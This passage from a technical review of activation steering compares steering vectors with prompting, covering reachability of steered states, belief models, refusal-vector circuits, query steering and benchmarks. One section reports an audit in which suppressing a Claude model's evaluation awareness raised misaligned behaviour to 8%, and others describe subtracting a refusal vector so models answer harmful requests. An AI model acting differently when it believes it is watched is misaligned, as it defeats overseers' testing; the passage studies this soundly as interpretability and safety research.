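Mishra and colleagues' second search allowed longer texts. They placed between 1 and 64 examples of the steered behaviour before a test question and ran the model without an edit. They then compared its activations, position by position, with the steered activations on the same question and answer. If the examples worked by producing the steered state, the distance between the two sets of activations should have shrunk as the examples took effect. In Llama, the model they describe in most detail, the distance was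 smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, although with 32 or 64 examples the behaviour came to resemble the steered behaviour. The other two models showed a flatter version of the same trend. The researchers conclude that examples and steering produce similar behaviour in different ways.

The measured distance alone is not enough to support this conclusion, because it includes all the other content that the 64 examples add, as well as the trait. Suppose activations had two entries, the first for the trait and the second for everything else in the context. Let the unedited state be $(0, 0)$, the steered state $(5, 0)$ and the state after 64 examples $(5, 12)$. The examples have produced the same amount of the trait as steering, yet their state is 12 units from the steered one, while the unedited state is only 5 away. A better test would compare only the component along the steering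 vector, or include 64 unrelated examples as a control.

When instructed to copy out a steered answer shown in the prompt, the Llama model did so word for word, but its activations at those positions still didn't match the steered ones. An automatic prompt optimiser also failed to produce a match.

### How close a match has to be

A state that no prompt produces exactly can still be practically the same as one that a particular prompt does produce. Adding a random vector only a billionth as long as the activation gives, with probability one, a state that no prompt can reach, yet it would leave the text practically unchanged. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that SipIt still recovers the original prompt if the error in the state at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the states that two different tokens would give there.

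The standard also separates prompts that have the same meaning. By the same theorems, "Please answer in German" and "Answer in German, please" lead to different activations, so neither prompt can reproduce the other's state. That difference isn't evidence that they change the language of the answer by different mechanisms. Likewise, a mismatch between a prompt and an edit isn't evidence of different mechanisms without some further property of the mismatch, such as its size or direction.

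The proofs also assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. An activation with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can take at most about $10^{19{,}728}$ values. There are $10^{20{,}000}$ prompts of exactly 4,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000, so some of them must share their final activation. The proof therefore no longer rules out a prompt that produces a given steered state, though this count doesn't show that one exists. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover such rounding. In practice, rounding seems to matter little at the prompt lengths people have tested. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits, and SipIt failed on steered activations in a 4-bit Llama as it had in the original.

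Whether some prompt comes close to a steered state is a separate problem, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Akar provides some evidence on it. He first added his "answer in German" vector at four layers, only at the formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's answer, and recorded the resulting activations. He then searched for a 20-token suffix to minimize the squared distance between the unedited model's activations at those tokens and the recorded ones, summed over positions and layers.

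| Model | Answers in German with the optimised suffix |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97% |

These figures come from 30 English questions per model, with a separate suffix for each question. On Gemma, the steering vector produced German in 90% of cases, only slightly more often than the suffixes that imitated it. A single suffix that Akar optimised on 20 questions also worked on 73% to 97% of 30 new questions, depending on the model.

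Akar's result is interesting because his search targeted activations and produced German only as a by-product. When he aimed the same search at a fixed German opening sentence instead, it succeeded on 37% of questions for Gemma and 83% for Qwen3-1.7B. He tried only one such sentence, so a better one might have narrowed the gap. The activations matched only approximately. The loss fell quickly for about 100 steps and then levelled off well above zero.

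Soft tokens came closer than real ones. With 20 soft tokens in place of words and the steering strength at half its usual value, Gemma answered in German 97% of the time, compared with 53% for a suffix of real tokens. When Akar replaced each soft token with the nearest word in the vocabulary, none of the answers were in German. The theorems of Mishra and colleagues do not apply to soft tokens, because continuous inputs no longer produce isolated points. Mishra and colleagues still failed to reproduce the steered answers with up to 15 soft tokens, but they were trying to recover particular texts, which is harder than getting a model to switch languages.

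Akar also tested the reverse, using the effect of each suffix as a steering vector. He averaged the change that the suffix caused in the activations over the 30 questions, then added this average with no suffix present. Gemma's answers were then in German 67% of the time, or 80% with the vector at double strength. The part of a text's effect that many questions share therefore also works as a steering vector.

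His target was modest, however, because it covered only a few formatting tokens. In a variant with a prefix instead of a suffix, he also required a match at the question's own tokens, and success on Gemma fell from 60% to 33%. Refusal, the other behaviour he studied, was also harder to reproduce from the input. Approximate matches exist for edits that change a simple trait at a few tokens, but they seem harder to find when the edit covers more positions.

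### Examples and steering as changes of belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) argue in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that prompts and steering both affect a model's output by changing its degree of belief in a latent concept, such as "I am playing this persona". Belief here means a probability that one can infer from the model's answers. In their account, examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept, and steering changes the prior, the belief that the model starts from.

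Let $c$ be the concept and $c'$ its absence. Bayes' rule, written with logarithms, makes the two influences additive:

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')} .$$

The last term is the evidence from the prompt $x$. Earlier work had found that later examples add less evidence than early ones, so Bigelow and colleagues let this term grow with the number of examples $N$ as $\gamma N^{1-\kappa}$ rather than in direct proportion to $N$. Here $\gamma$ sets the weight of the evidence, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the contribution of each new example shrinks.

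The steering term follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If a linear classifier can read the concept from an activation $h$, the log odds are $w \cdot h$ plus a constant, for some fixed vector $w$. Adding $\alpha v$ changes them by $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$, which is the same amount for every prompt. A shift that doesn't depend on the evidence is what a change of prior looks like. With $a = w \cdot v$ and $b$ for the original prior, the full model is

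$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a\alpha + b + \gamma N^{1-\kappa} .$$

Suppose $b = -6$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. Without steering, the log odds are $\sqrt{N} - 6$, so the model reaches even odds after 36 examples. The probability rises fairly abruptly, from 12% at 16 examples to 88% at 64. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ lowers the number of examples needed for even odds to 16, and $\alpha = 2$ lowers it to 4, whereas $\alpha = -1$ raises it to 64.

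The model predicts that the probability of a persona-consistent answer will follow an S-shaped curve as the examples accumulate, and another as steering strength increases. It also predicts that the two effects will add in log odds, so one can calculate how many examples a language model needs at a given steering strength before its behaviour flips.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism. For each persona, they gave Llama 1,000 statements and asked whether it would say each one. They put up to 128 answered questions before the test question and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Their predictive model, which has four fitted parameters, gave predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit that correlated with the observed probabilities at $r = 0.98$. The correlation for the crossover points was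 0.97. They report similar results for two other language models of about the same size and for a task with permuted sentiment labels.

A high correlation is easier to get here than it sounds, because the curves rise smoothly from near zero to near one and the fit usually includes strengths on both sides of the one left out. The additivity is more informative, because the effect of steering could easily have depended on the number of examples. The measure covers only one yes-or-no token, not free text.

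Mishra and colleagues accept the account as a useful abstraction but see a "fundamental disconnect at the level of internal behavior". Steering can move activations to states that no sequence of examples produces, so they do not consider it mechanistically equivalent to prompting with examples.

This reply does not address the most defensible version of the belief account, which requires the two states to match only in the component of the activation that later layers use to judge the concept. Very many different states share any given value of that component. In the earlier example, $(5, 0)$ and $(5, 12)$ express the same belief in this sense. Proving that they are different points does not refute the account, and neither does showing that they are far apart if later layers ignore the rest of the activation.

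The account has other weaknesses, some of which Bigelow and colleagues report themselves. The relation holds only within a range of strengths, beyond which the behaviour stops changing steadily. They suggest that very strong steering pushes activations out of the region where the belief is defined. This is how the worry about unreachable states arises in practice, and it depends on how strong the edit is. Steering had no clear effect in one further model, phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues also extracted steering vectors from prompts that already contained several examples. These vectors should have been at least as effective as the usual ones if examples and steering changed the same internal quantity, but at equal length they were weaker, and the researchers can't yet explain why. The equation describes behaviour well over moderate strengths, but nobody has shown that examples and steering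 produce that behaviour through the same component of the activations.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Another result bears on how much the exact position of a steered state can matter. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, consider small edits, whose effect on the logits is roughly linear:

$$\text{logits}(h + \alpha v) \approx \text{logits}(h) + \alpha J v .$$

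The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each entry of the activation. If a vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then adding $v$ or $v + v_0$ to the activation has the same effect on the logits to first order, so we cannot distinguish the two by observing small edits. For example, in a model with a three-entry activation and two logits, the first logit might be the sum of the first and third entries, while the second depends only on the second entry. The vectors $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$ are perpendicular, but adding either one raises the first logit by 2 and leaves the second unchanged.

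If language models behave like this, a steered state that no prompt can produce could still have the same effect as one that a prompt can produce, since the two might differ mostly in components that do not affect the output. The result also means that making answers more honest with a steering vector does not show that the model represents honesty along that direction, because other directions would have worked too.

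It is less clear how far real models fit this description. Adding $v_0$ changes the final logits directly through the residual stream, so later layers would have to cancel that contribution for $J v_0$ to be exactly zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that the ignored space is very large, but they never compute $J$. They count the directions in which activations vary across 200 prompts and treat the remaining directions as having no effect. Two hundred activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so this method would count at least 95% of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B as having no effect, whatever their actual effect. The output may also respond strongly to directions in which natural activations don't vary.

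Their behavioural tests use that model and Qwen2.5-3B, with five traits such as formality and politeness. They compared steering with $v$ to steering with $v$ plus a random perpendicular vector of length one, and had classifiers rate the texts. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. If $v$ is much longer than one, which their recipe allows, the added vector would make little difference simply because it is so short. In a further test, the difference was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

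They also measured the logits directly after adding to $v$ a perpendicular vector of the same length. This moved the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. They read this as support for equivalence, but simple geometry predicts something similar. Adding a vector of length $L$ changes the edit by $L$, while replacing a vector of that length with a perpendicular one changes it by $\sqrt{2}\,L$, a ratio of 0.71. The logits clearly did move, so the evidence fits a weaker claim, that many random additions to a steering vector have little effect on the trait in question even when they change the output in other ways.

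### What steering shows about ordinary behaviour

Developers sometimes use steering to find out how a model would behave if it did not recognise that it was being tested. Mishra and colleagues summarise one such audit, reported by Anthropic, in which a Claude model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. Unsafe behaviour increased when the auditors steered the model to suppress its awareness of being evaluated, and the rate of misaligned behaviour reached 8% with one steering vector. They call the model Claude 4.5 but cite the system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests) for the earlier Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so the details need checking against Anthropic's own account.

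The model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, and the edit may have removed that recognition. Alternatively, the edit may have disturbed the model in a way unrelated to awareness and made it less careful. Non-surjectivity does not favour the second explanation, since the theorem applies equally to edits that disturb nothing. The size of the edit and the effect of other vectors of the same length matter more. If random vectors raised the rate just as much, the result would be weak evidence about awareness. Non-identifiability makes the question harder, because a vector that lowers signs of awareness may also contain components that affect caution directly.

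Text prompts can help distinguish these explanations. If auditors rewrite the tests to look more like ordinary use and unsafe behaviour rises without any internal edit, that supports the first explanation. A more direct check, suggested by Akar's method, is to search for inputs that bring the model near the steered state and see whether the behaviour follows. For safeguards in general, Mishra and colleagues recommend separately reporting what steering can bypass and what text can bypass, because success with one does not imply success with the other.

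The 8% rate comes from an edited model. It shows that the later layers can produce misaligned behaviour from activations like the edited ones, so auditors have reason to look for the same behaviour in unedited runs. The rate is not an estimate of how often users would encounter this behaviour, because that also depends on how often real conversations produce states that the later layers treat the same way.

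## Which parts of the network carry a steering vector to the output

Researchers test how much each route out of an edited position matters by blocking it and measuring how much of the steering effect remains.

### The injected-token hypothesis

In their 2023 work on GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues considered whether steering just makes the model process the prompt as if it contained an extra token. A vector made from the word "weddings" might have this effect because layers only add to the residual stream, so the vector still contains that word's embedding.

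One experiment used a vector for anger, the difference between a model's activations on "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20, multiplied by ten. With this vector, the model continued "I think you're" with abuse. Adding the difference between the two words' embeddings, which no layer had processed, at layer 20 instead produced little or no anger. A difference taken just before layer 2 had an intermediate effect, and the model insulted the reader in some samples and complimented them in others.

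Turner and colleagues concluded that much of the vector's effectiveness comes from processing in the early layers. But the test does not fully separate the effect of a vector's content from the effect of its length. Activations are much shorter at the start of the network and grow sharply between layers 0 and 2, so the early vectors may have been weaker partly because they were shorter.

A second test compared the weddings vector with placing the word "weddings" before each sentence. On sentences about weddings, both helped about equally, lowering perplexity (which is lower when a model predicts a text better) to 0.875 and 0.890 times its normal value, respectively. On unrelated sentences, the vector made almost no difference (0.994), while the extra word raised perplexity by 13%, so the vector did not act like this particular prompt. These tests concern what a steering vector contains and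 do not show which later components use it.

### Blocking one path at a time

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the path of a refusal vector through the chat models Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Adding this difference-in-means vector makes a model decline harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer requests it would normally decline. They edited one layer per model, at every token of the prompt and the answer.

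One study first looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that carries the steering effect. It treated the network as a graph whose edges run from the output of one component to the input of a later one. For each edge, it estimated how far the model's preference would shift from the unsteered next token to the steered one if only that edge carried its steered signal. A circuit with about a tenth of the edges recovered 85% of the steering effect, while the edges outside it recovered almost none.

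In Gemma and Llama, the researchers repeated the search with vectors they trained using two other methods. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A circuit found for one vector also worked for the others. Very different vectors can therefore have the same effect on behaviour by acting through largely the same components.

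In all three models, almost all of the most important edges led into values, MLPs and the final unembedding rather than queries or keys. This suggested that steering changes what attention heads copy much more than which positions they attend to. Cheng and colleagues then tested this with interventions.

To freeze the attention weights, they ran the model twice for every new token. They first ran it without steering and stored the attention weights of every head. They then ran it on the same text with steering, but replaced the attention weights in every layer with the stored ones. They added the next token from the second run to the text and repeated both runs. Each head therefore attended to the same positions as it would have without the vector, but the values it copied came from steered activations.

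They froze the OV circuit in the same alternating way, replacing the steered values with unsteered ones. This removed every change to the values, including those that arrive indirectly through earlier heads and MLPs. To isolate the vector's direct effect on the values, they subtracted the suitably normalised vector from the input to each value computation and left everything else steered. They removed the direct effect on each MLP with a similar subtraction at its input.

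The table shows how many percentage points of the steering effect each intervention removed, averaged over 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests.

| Blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to attention weights | 4.5 | 13 | 9 | 8.8 |
| All changes to values | 65.5 | 78 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| Direct effect on values | 47.5 | 62 | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 26 | 63 | 46.5 | 45.2 |

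The first average is a performance drop of 8.83 percentage points, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as 8.83%. On harmful requests in Gemma, for instance, steering's success rate fell from 80% to 74%.

Freezing attention weights blocks only the vector's immediate influence on where heads attend. Steering can still affect attention through the text, because the unsteered run that supplies the weights processes text that steered runs have already written. If the answer has opened with an apology, the stored weights reflect it. The set-up also favours a small result because the vector is present at every position, so its effect on the keys largely cancels in the softmax, as the algebra of a single head predicts. But its effect on the queries does not cancel, and there was no theoretical reason to expect freezing it to matter so little.

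Blocking all changes to the values loses 64.0 points, and the direct effect on the values accounts for 47.0 of them, or 73.4%. This ratio ranges from 65% in Qwen to 79% in Llama. It compares the results of two experiments, and such ratios can't be added up as shares of a total, because some of the signal passes through an MLP and then through the values of a later layer, so blocking either step stops it.

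The direct value effect has a simple form. For a steering vector $v$, each head adds a multiple of the fixed vector

$$W_O W_V (g \odot v),$$

where $g$ holds the learned scaling factors of the normalisation and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The prompt affects only the size of this contribution. Because every position carries the vector, the contribution arrives wherever the head happens to look.

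Cheng and colleagues multiplied these fixed vectors by the unembedding matrix, which shows the tokens they would promote if they went straight to the output. One head in Gemma promoted words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", and another promoted beginnings of negations such as "wouldn" and "don". One of the trained steering vectors looked like noise when decoded directly, with "httphttps" among its top tokens, but several heads turned it into words about safety and refusal. The published examples were selected from each head's top 20 tokens, so they are more useful as illustrations than as measurements. One important head counteracted the edit by removing content related to harm.

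This is the best evidence so far that an edit can use routes that formed in training for other purposes. The heads' weights turn the vector into relevant content even though they weren't trained to process it. However, Cheng and colleagues compared only the circuits of different steering vectors, so their results cannot show whether a model uses the same circuit when it refuses without steering.

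The MLPs deserve more attention than they get in the headline result. On average, blocking the direct effect on MLPs weakened steering almost as much as blocking the direct effect on values, and in Qwen it weakened steering considerably more. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the MLPs closely and that some findings may be specific to refusal. The value experiments also cannot measure how much of the effect depends on the stored values of earlier tokens, because they do not separate what a token reads from earlier positions and what it reads from its own.

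### Steering through queries alone

Luo and colleagues studied a method in which steering vectors can affect the output only by changing attention weights. They added the vectors to the queries in every head of every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-9B, and added nothing to the residual stream.

An attention head normally concentrates on very few tokens. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. Luo and colleagues call these tokens the focus set and the rest the tail. Query steering often moved attention from the focus set to the tail, more so as steering strength increased.

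On one school maths problem, a model steered with a power-seeking vector wrote that "the cost of the pizza is not provided", although the price was in the question. The sentence is fluent but wrong, probably because the steered heads no longer gave enough weight to the tokens that contained the price.

As a remedy, Luo and colleagues tried removing some of the parts of the steering vector that change the relative scores of different tokens. Removing all of them would cancel query steering by definition. They found the main directions in which keys vary and removed them from the vector one at a time. By the time they had removed directions that account for 20% of the variance, performance on other tasks had recovered, but most of the gain in truthfulness was gone. The directions that make query steering work overlap heavily with those along which keys differ most.

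Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes a narrower set of directions. For a focus token $a$ and a tail token $b$, it collects the differences between their keys over a sample of ordinary tasks:

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(k_a - k_b)(k_a - k_b)^\top\big].$$

The quantity $r^\top \Sigma\, r$ measures how strongly the query steering vector $r$ disturbs the balance between focus and tail. SKOP finds the few directions that account for 90% of the total in $\Sigma$ and removes the components of $r$ along them.

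Take two focus tokens with keys $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and a tail token with key $(0, 0)$. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the first coordinate contains exactly 90% of the total. The steering vector $(-1, 1)$ changes the focus tokens' scores by $-2$ and $-4$ and leaves the tail token's score at zero, so attention flows to the tail. After the projection, the vector is $(0, 1)$. It changes the scores by $+1$, $-1$ and $0$, which moves attention mainly from one focus token to the other.

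SKOP applies the projection only to the 20% of heads where steering disturbs this balance most, and the other heads keep their original vectors. On Llama, it retained over 95% of the effect of plain query steering. Luo and colleagues report that SKOP reduced the loss of performance on unrelated tasks by a factor of 5 to 7. In their Llama results, plain query steering lowered the average over four benchmarks from 59.6 to 26.6, while SKOP lowered it to 55.5, a loss about eight times smaller.

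The advantage also appeared in one long-text task, tested on one model. The model had to find a stated fact in a text of up to 16,000 tokens while steering pushed it to put its answer in quotation marks. At 16,000 tokens, retrieval accuracy was 98% without steering, 73% with plain query steering and 88% with SKOP. With SKOP, the model followed the format in 72% of cases, twice as often as with plain query steering.

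It is less clear why SKOP keeps so much of the steering effect. Luo and colleagues suspect that attention shifts within the focus set produce most of it, as in the small example, but they have not ruled out other changes. Four fifths of the heads keep their original vectors, but this is not the whole explanation. In a separate test of the heads that SKOP changes, the retained part of the vector produced most of the steering effect and the removed part caused most of the damage.

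### Why the two results are compatible

Cheng and colleagues found that a steering vector hardly needs to change attention weights, whereas Luo and colleagues found that small restrictions on such changes remove most of the effect. The two groups edited different parts of the network, which is enough to explain the difference. Luo and colleagues edited queries, which affect the output only through attention weights, so freezing those weights in every layer would reduce the effect to exactly zero. Cheng and colleagues edited the residual stream, which can also affect the output through values, MLPs and the final logits. In the refusal experiments, these other paths were nearly sufficient.

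The studies also measured different things. Cheng and colleagues measured whether the model still refused or complied, not whether it could still do a task such as finding the price of a pizza. An edit to the residual stream might produce the intended trait through the values but reduce accuracy by shifting the queries. If so, freezing the attention weights during ordinary steering should preserve most of the trait and restore much of the lost accuracy. Neither group reports this experiment, and Luo and colleagues leave edits to the residual stream for future work.

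They included such an edit as a baseline, and it lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 75% to 14%. But they edited every layer, while Cheng and colleagues edited only one, and the result doesn't show which path caused the drop. The traits also differ. Refusals are similar across many requests, so a nearly constant contribution from each attention head may be enough to produce them. Traits that require the model to draw on different parts of the prompt may depend more on attention weights.

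### Changes of angle and length

Lost attention explains how a steered model can make fluent mistakes. Very strong edits can also make the text incoherent, partly because adding a vector to an activation changes both the activation's direction and its length. Suppose an activation of length 10 is perpendicular to the steering direction. Adding a vector of length 10 gives a state of length 14.1, whose cosine with that direction is 0.71. The same edit to an activation of length 40 gives a cosine of only 0.24 and hardly changes the length, so the same steering strength has different effects at tokens whose activations differ in length.

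Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated changes in an activation's direction from changes in its length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They found that the direction carries the information about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Linear classifiers for these concepts worked almost equally well on full activations and on activations rescaled to length one, while classifiers given only the length performed near chance.

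This seems to favour methods that rotate an activation towards the steering direction and keep its length fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva compared such a rotation with plain addition, choosing the strength of the addition separately for each token so that both methods reached the same cosine $\gamma$. For an activation $x$ with a component $x_\perp$ perpendicular to the steering direction, the resulting lengths are

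$$\|y_{\text{rot}}\| = \|x\|, \qquad \|y_{\text{add}}\| = \frac{\|x_\perp\|}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} .$$

If $\gamma = 0.7$ and the activation starts perpendicular to the steering direction, addition makes the activation 1.4 times as long and leaves its original content intact. Rotation keeps the length the same but shrinks the original content to 71% of its size. The two methods behaved similarly at weak settings, but at strong settings rotation raised perplexity much more than addition did and damaged general knowledge more.

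At $\gamma = 0.7$, making the rotated state 20% longer without changing its angle reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of the steered trait moved by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. This was the largest increase tested, and it always gave the lowest perplexity at this angle, so the best length may be longer still.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered state of fixed length has too little room left for the other information that fluent text requires. Layer normalisation complicates this explanation. After normalisation, two states that point in the same direction give the next block the same input, with the same share of other information, whatever their original lengths. Length matters when the block adds its output to the stream, because an output of a given size changes a short state more than a long one. A longer steered state may therefore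 help by limiting how much later layers can change it, although nobody has tested this explanation directly.

They also found that length does not always matter. In ordinary steering with one fixed strength for all tokens, rescaling each edited activation to its original length changed the model's behaviour very little. The large effect of length appeared when they forced every token to the same cosine. Two methods that both preserve length produced very different perplexities, depending on how they distributed the rotation among tokens. One reason may be that ordinary addition turns a very long activation only slightly, whereas a fixed rotation turns it as far as any other. In Llama and Qwen, the first token has an unusual length, and many later tokens attend to it. All these experiments edited a single layer, three quarters of the way through the network.

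### Leaving the region of normal activations

Even a state of normal length can be unlike anything the model usually computes. Normal activations may lie near a curved surface, or manifold, inside the much larger activation space. For comparison, if two points are a quarter-turn apart on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.71 from the centre, so it lies inside the circle. Continuing the line past the second point leads further and further outside the circle. If an activation leaves the manifold in the same way, later layers would have to process a state that training did little to prepare them for.

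Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, looked for such curvature in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. They trained autoencoders, which compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them. They then compared the length of the shortest path along the learned surface with the straight-line distance between the compressed points. The ratio of the two often differed considerably from 1, which they interpret as evidence of curvature. But as the main text defines it, the ratio also depends on the scale of the compressed coordinates. A flat surface that appears at a third of its true size in those coordinates would give a ratio of 3.

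To show the breakdown, they placed two classes of artificial points on patches of a sphere and steered points from one class to the other. When the sphere was only slightly curved, straight-line steering worked about as well as their own method, which follows a curved path. At high curvature, straight-line steering pushed points far off the surface, while the curved method kept them about three times as close to it. The more curved spheres were also smaller, but the range of steering strengths stayed the same, so part of the failure may come from steps that were too long for the sphere. Oversized steering vectors in real models could plausibly fail in the same way.

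The curved method had mixed results on the two language models. It raised the probability of power-seeking answers in Llama by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight-line steering, but was much worse at making Llama rude or humorous. In Phi, it matched or beat straight-line steering on seven of eight traits. These tests measured how much of a trait appeared, so they do not show that the steered activations had left the normal region or that leaving it caused the failures.

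Raval and colleagues offer another explanation that does not require curvature. They grouped Llama's activations on questions about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, and computed a steering vector for each group. These vectors differed substantially from the one for the whole dataset, which is therefore a compromise that may suit some prompts badly. However, corrigibility was the only multiple-choice trait in this model on which straight-line steering did better, by 21 points to 17, so even if the geometry is right, it did not predict which method would work better.

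In the rotation experiments, rotating an activation preserved its length, yet strong rotations damaged the text more than additions that changed the length. If steered models break because their activations leave the normal region, as the manifold account holds, the boundary of that region must depend on direction as well as length, and perhaps on the rest of the context. One could test this in a real model by measuring the distance from each steered state to the nearest natural ones and checking whether it predicts incoherent text better than steering strength alone does.

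## Steering and prompting compared over the course of an answer

The attention algebra compares a prompt with an edit at a single step, while benchmarks do so over whole answers and can also measure what else changes along with the trait.

### From AxBench to a wider count of the damage

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, uses 500 target concepts. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each method has to make the model bring a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model then gives each answer 0 to 2 points for the presence of the concept ($C$), for fluency ($F$) and for relevance to the instruction ($I$). The score is the harmonic mean

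$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/F + 1/I},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. An answer that is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the question scores nothing.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists scores for two sizes of Gemma 2. The last two rows of the table give scores for later methods, and the other scores come from AxBench.

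| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of one autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained by gradient descent | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer, a network that produces vectors on request | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR, Heyman and Vandeputte's own method | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Prompting scored about four times as high as the difference in means on the smaller model and over three times as high on the larger one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, suggest that such gaps arise because a prompt uses the model's trained ability to follow instructions, whereas a difference in means is calculated without testing how the resulting vector affects an answer. The trained vector's better score fits this explanation, since its training did involve text.

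As the last rows show, steering methods have since overtaken prompting on AxBench. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested whether this lead holds when more side effects are measured. Their suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, on the same two Gemma models. Besides fluency and relevance, it measures language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks, social bias and truthfulness. They averaged eleven such side effects with equal weight and plotted the average against how strongly the output expressed the concept. No activation steering method produced stronger expression of the concept than prompting without also having worse side effects on average.

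Across 50 concepts on the smaller model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 points and lowered relevance by 0.11. A-PSR raised the concept score more, by 1.31, but lowered relevance by 0.48. The difference in means raised the concept score by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26.

Prompting isn't better for every purpose. Some steering methods express a concept more strongly than the prompts did, and users can adjust the steering strength continuously. Individual methods also beat prompting on particular capabilities, so someone who needs only one of those capabilities might weigh the side effects differently. The figures above are for prompts that a language model wrote separately for each concept. A fixed template did worse on both counts, gaining 0.77 points and losing 0.30 in relevance.

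Yang and colleagues also gave the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, prompting kept all of its gain in the overall score, A-PSR kept 92% and the difference in means kept 46%. With the difference in means, the concept still came through as strongly as in English, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58.

### The edit that a prompt makes

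Heyman and Vandeputte treat a prompt as an edit that the model makes to its own activations, and they measure it by subtraction. Let $x$ be a question, $x'$ the same question with an added instruction such as "flatter the user", and $y'$ the answer the model writes to $x'$. They run the model over the same answer $y'$ twice, once after each prompt, and subtract the activations at every answer token:

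$$\Delta_i = h_i(x', y') - h_i(x, y').$$

The answer text is the same in both runs, so the difference comes only from the information that attention carries from the differing prompts to the answer tokens.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the edit produced by an instruction to be sycophantic was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. It was strongest at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could turn towards flattery or away from it. A constant steering vector pushes equally hard at every token, whereas the effect of a prompt varies because, as the single-head algebra shows, the share of attention the prompt receives depends on each token's query.

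The prompt's edit also varies between layers. Heyman and Vandeputte isolated each layer's contribution and found that some layers added almost nothing after the first few tokens of the question, and that these were interleaved with more active ones. Steering at a single layer seems to work best near the layer where the prompt's large contributions end. Earlier researchers had searched for the best layer at which to add persona vectors, and in eight of nine combinations of model and trait, they chose the last layer where the prompt made a large contribution or the layer after it.

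To imitate these edits, Heyman and Vandeputte built prompt steering replacement (PSR) models, which use one direction $z$ but set its strength separately for each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b).$$

The coefficient $\lambda(h)$ is a ReLU probe, a linear function of the activation with negative results set to zero. At a token where $w \cdot h + b$ is $-0.4$, the method adds nothing, and where it is 1.5, the method adds $1.5\,\alpha z$. The vector $w$ acts like a prompt's key, since its product with the activation determines how much of $z$ the token receives. S-PSR edits one layer, while A-PSR edits every layer, with separate parameters for each.

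Two training objectives were tested for the module. The first minimises the mean squared error between the edited activations and those of the prompted run, which teaches the module to copy the prompt's internal effect. The second maximises the probability of the prompted answer without requiring the activations to match. On two of the three benchmarks, the answers kept for training were mainly coherent ones in which the prompt had worked, so the module can perform better than the prompting it learned from.

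They first tested three unpleasant personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) on three chat models. They adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared how strongly the trait appeared in each on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
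| Constant vector trained on activations, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| S-PSR trained on activations | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
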